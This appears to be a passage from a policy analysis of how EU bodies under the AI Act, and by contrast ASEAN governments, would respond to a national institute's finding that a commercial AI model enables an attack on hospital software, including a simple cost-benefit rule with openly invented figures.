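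The BNetzA can easily inform the AI Office, because the two bodies already exchange information, but getting the Office to act takes a more formal request. The BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, though the text in activemind.legal's *Article 88* sets no deadline for a reply. It can also make a request about the chatbot, naming the provider, the facts and the rule it suspects the provider of breaking. The Office must then say within four months whether it will act.

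For a model with systemic risk, the Commission's scientific panel could get a formal answer from the Office much faster than a national regulator could. The panel also advises national authorities, so the BNetzA could take the German findings to it. If at least 31 of the panel's 60 members support an alert, the Office has two weeks from receiving the complete document to process it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

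The Office would probably talk to the developer before ordering a test. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions as its "first tool of choice". If the discussions don't resolve the matter, the Office can repeat the test with its own staff, its contractors or outside experts, after consulting the AI Board. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and didn't expect to meet again until early March. The Act doesn't require the Office to consult the Board at a meeting, and in an urgent case the Office shouldn't wait for one. The French institute might produce a second result sooner, since it has agreed to cooperate with the German one.

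Under the Act's rules for such models, only the Commission can order the developer to change or withdraw the model. If the developer promises to fix the problem, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission make the promise binding and close the matter. This may be the best outcome, because the developer can start the repair while officials are still drafting the decision.

In the meantime, Germany can stop using the chatbot in its ministries and help hospitals repair their software. The BNetzA can also act against a German company that has built a high-risk product on the model. If it can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the Office, which must, within 30 days, supply what it considers relevant.

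### If the Office and the German institute disagree

If the AI Office repeats the test and finds little danger, the two teams may have tested different versions of the model, or given it different tools or a different number of attempts. Each team should rerun the other's test in exactly the same way. If the results then match, the teams disagree only about which test better represents a real attacker. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that institutes sometimes interpret the same results separately when the methods are uncertain, so a disagreement may be useful evidence that a test isn't yet reliable.

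Governments can't always wait for this. A rough rule is to take a measure costing C if the probability p that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm H that the measure would prevent, is greater than C. The measure is worth taking when:

p > C/H

Suppose an attack would cause €100 million of harm, and the German institute puts the probability of the danger at 40% while the Office puts it at 5%. These figures and the costs below are invented.

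| Measure | Cost | Probability needed | German institute (40%) | AI Office (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn hospitals | €1 million | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Make the developer block the technique | €10 million | 10% | Yes | No |
| Suspend sales of the model | €50 million | 50% | No | No |

The regional and national institutes assess the danger very differently, but they disagree about only one of the three measures, whether the developer must block the technique. They should warn the hospitals immediately and spend their effort on resolving that disagreement. The rule simplifies by assuming that each measure prevents all the harm. It also ignores that a suspension would mostly hurt the developer, while an attack would mostly hurt hospitals and patients.

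The Commission has the final say on the disputed measure. If it declines the request about the chatbot, it must give the German authorities its reasons, but Article 88 does not require this for the model. Germany could raise the matter at the AI Board, publish its findings or sue the Commission for failing to act. A court case would be slow and hard to win, because the Act says only that the Commission "may" request measures.

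If the Office found the danger serious and the German institute did not, the Commission could still order a repair or a recall throughout the EU. The German institute could argue against the decision but couldn't exempt Germany from it.

The EU could improve this arrangement without changing who decides. The Office could promise to answer a national institute's urgent finding about a model within two weeks, the same deadline it has for an alert from the panel. It could also publish a short explanation when it disagrees with a finding, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

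### The same discovery in Southeast Asia

Suppose Singapore's institute discovers the same technique, and hospitals in Malaysia, Thailand and Laos use the vulnerable software. The institute would tell the developer and Singapore's cybersecurity officials. Singapore could also warn the other ASEAN members through the platform their computer emergency response teams already share, but no ASEAN rule on AI requires it to. If the ASEAN AI Safety Network's planned secretariat has opened by then, it could explain the finding to ministries with few specialists.

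No regional laboratory could repeat the test. Singapore could ask the British or Japanese institute, both of which it already works with in the international network. A university in Thailand could also try, since the model is commercially available and the test needs no special access. The quality of the repeat test would depend on who was available to run it.

Each government would then decide what to do under its own laws. Singapore might persuade the developer to block the technique for everyone, which would protect Laos as well. If the developer refused, Singapore could try to restrict the model at home but could do nothing about its use elsewhere. Malaysia might warn hospitals, and another member might wait to see whether an attack happened.

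ASEAN has no body above its member governments with its own test result and the power to decide, so any disagreement would be between governments, and any of them could delay or weaken a joint statement. Singapore could still publish its own findings, but smaller members might not know whether to believe a neighbour's warning or the developer's denial.

The EU's procedure might take months, but it ends in one decision that covers 27 countries. In ASEAN, hospitals in Singapore could be safe within days while hospitals in Laos stayed exposed for a year.

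ASEAN could reduce this gap without a laboratory or a treaty. Its members could agree that the secretariat will forward any member's urgent warning to all the others within a day, without asking for their approval. A government that disagreed could attach its reasons but couldn't stop the message. Members would need consensus only to adopt the rule, not to send each warning.
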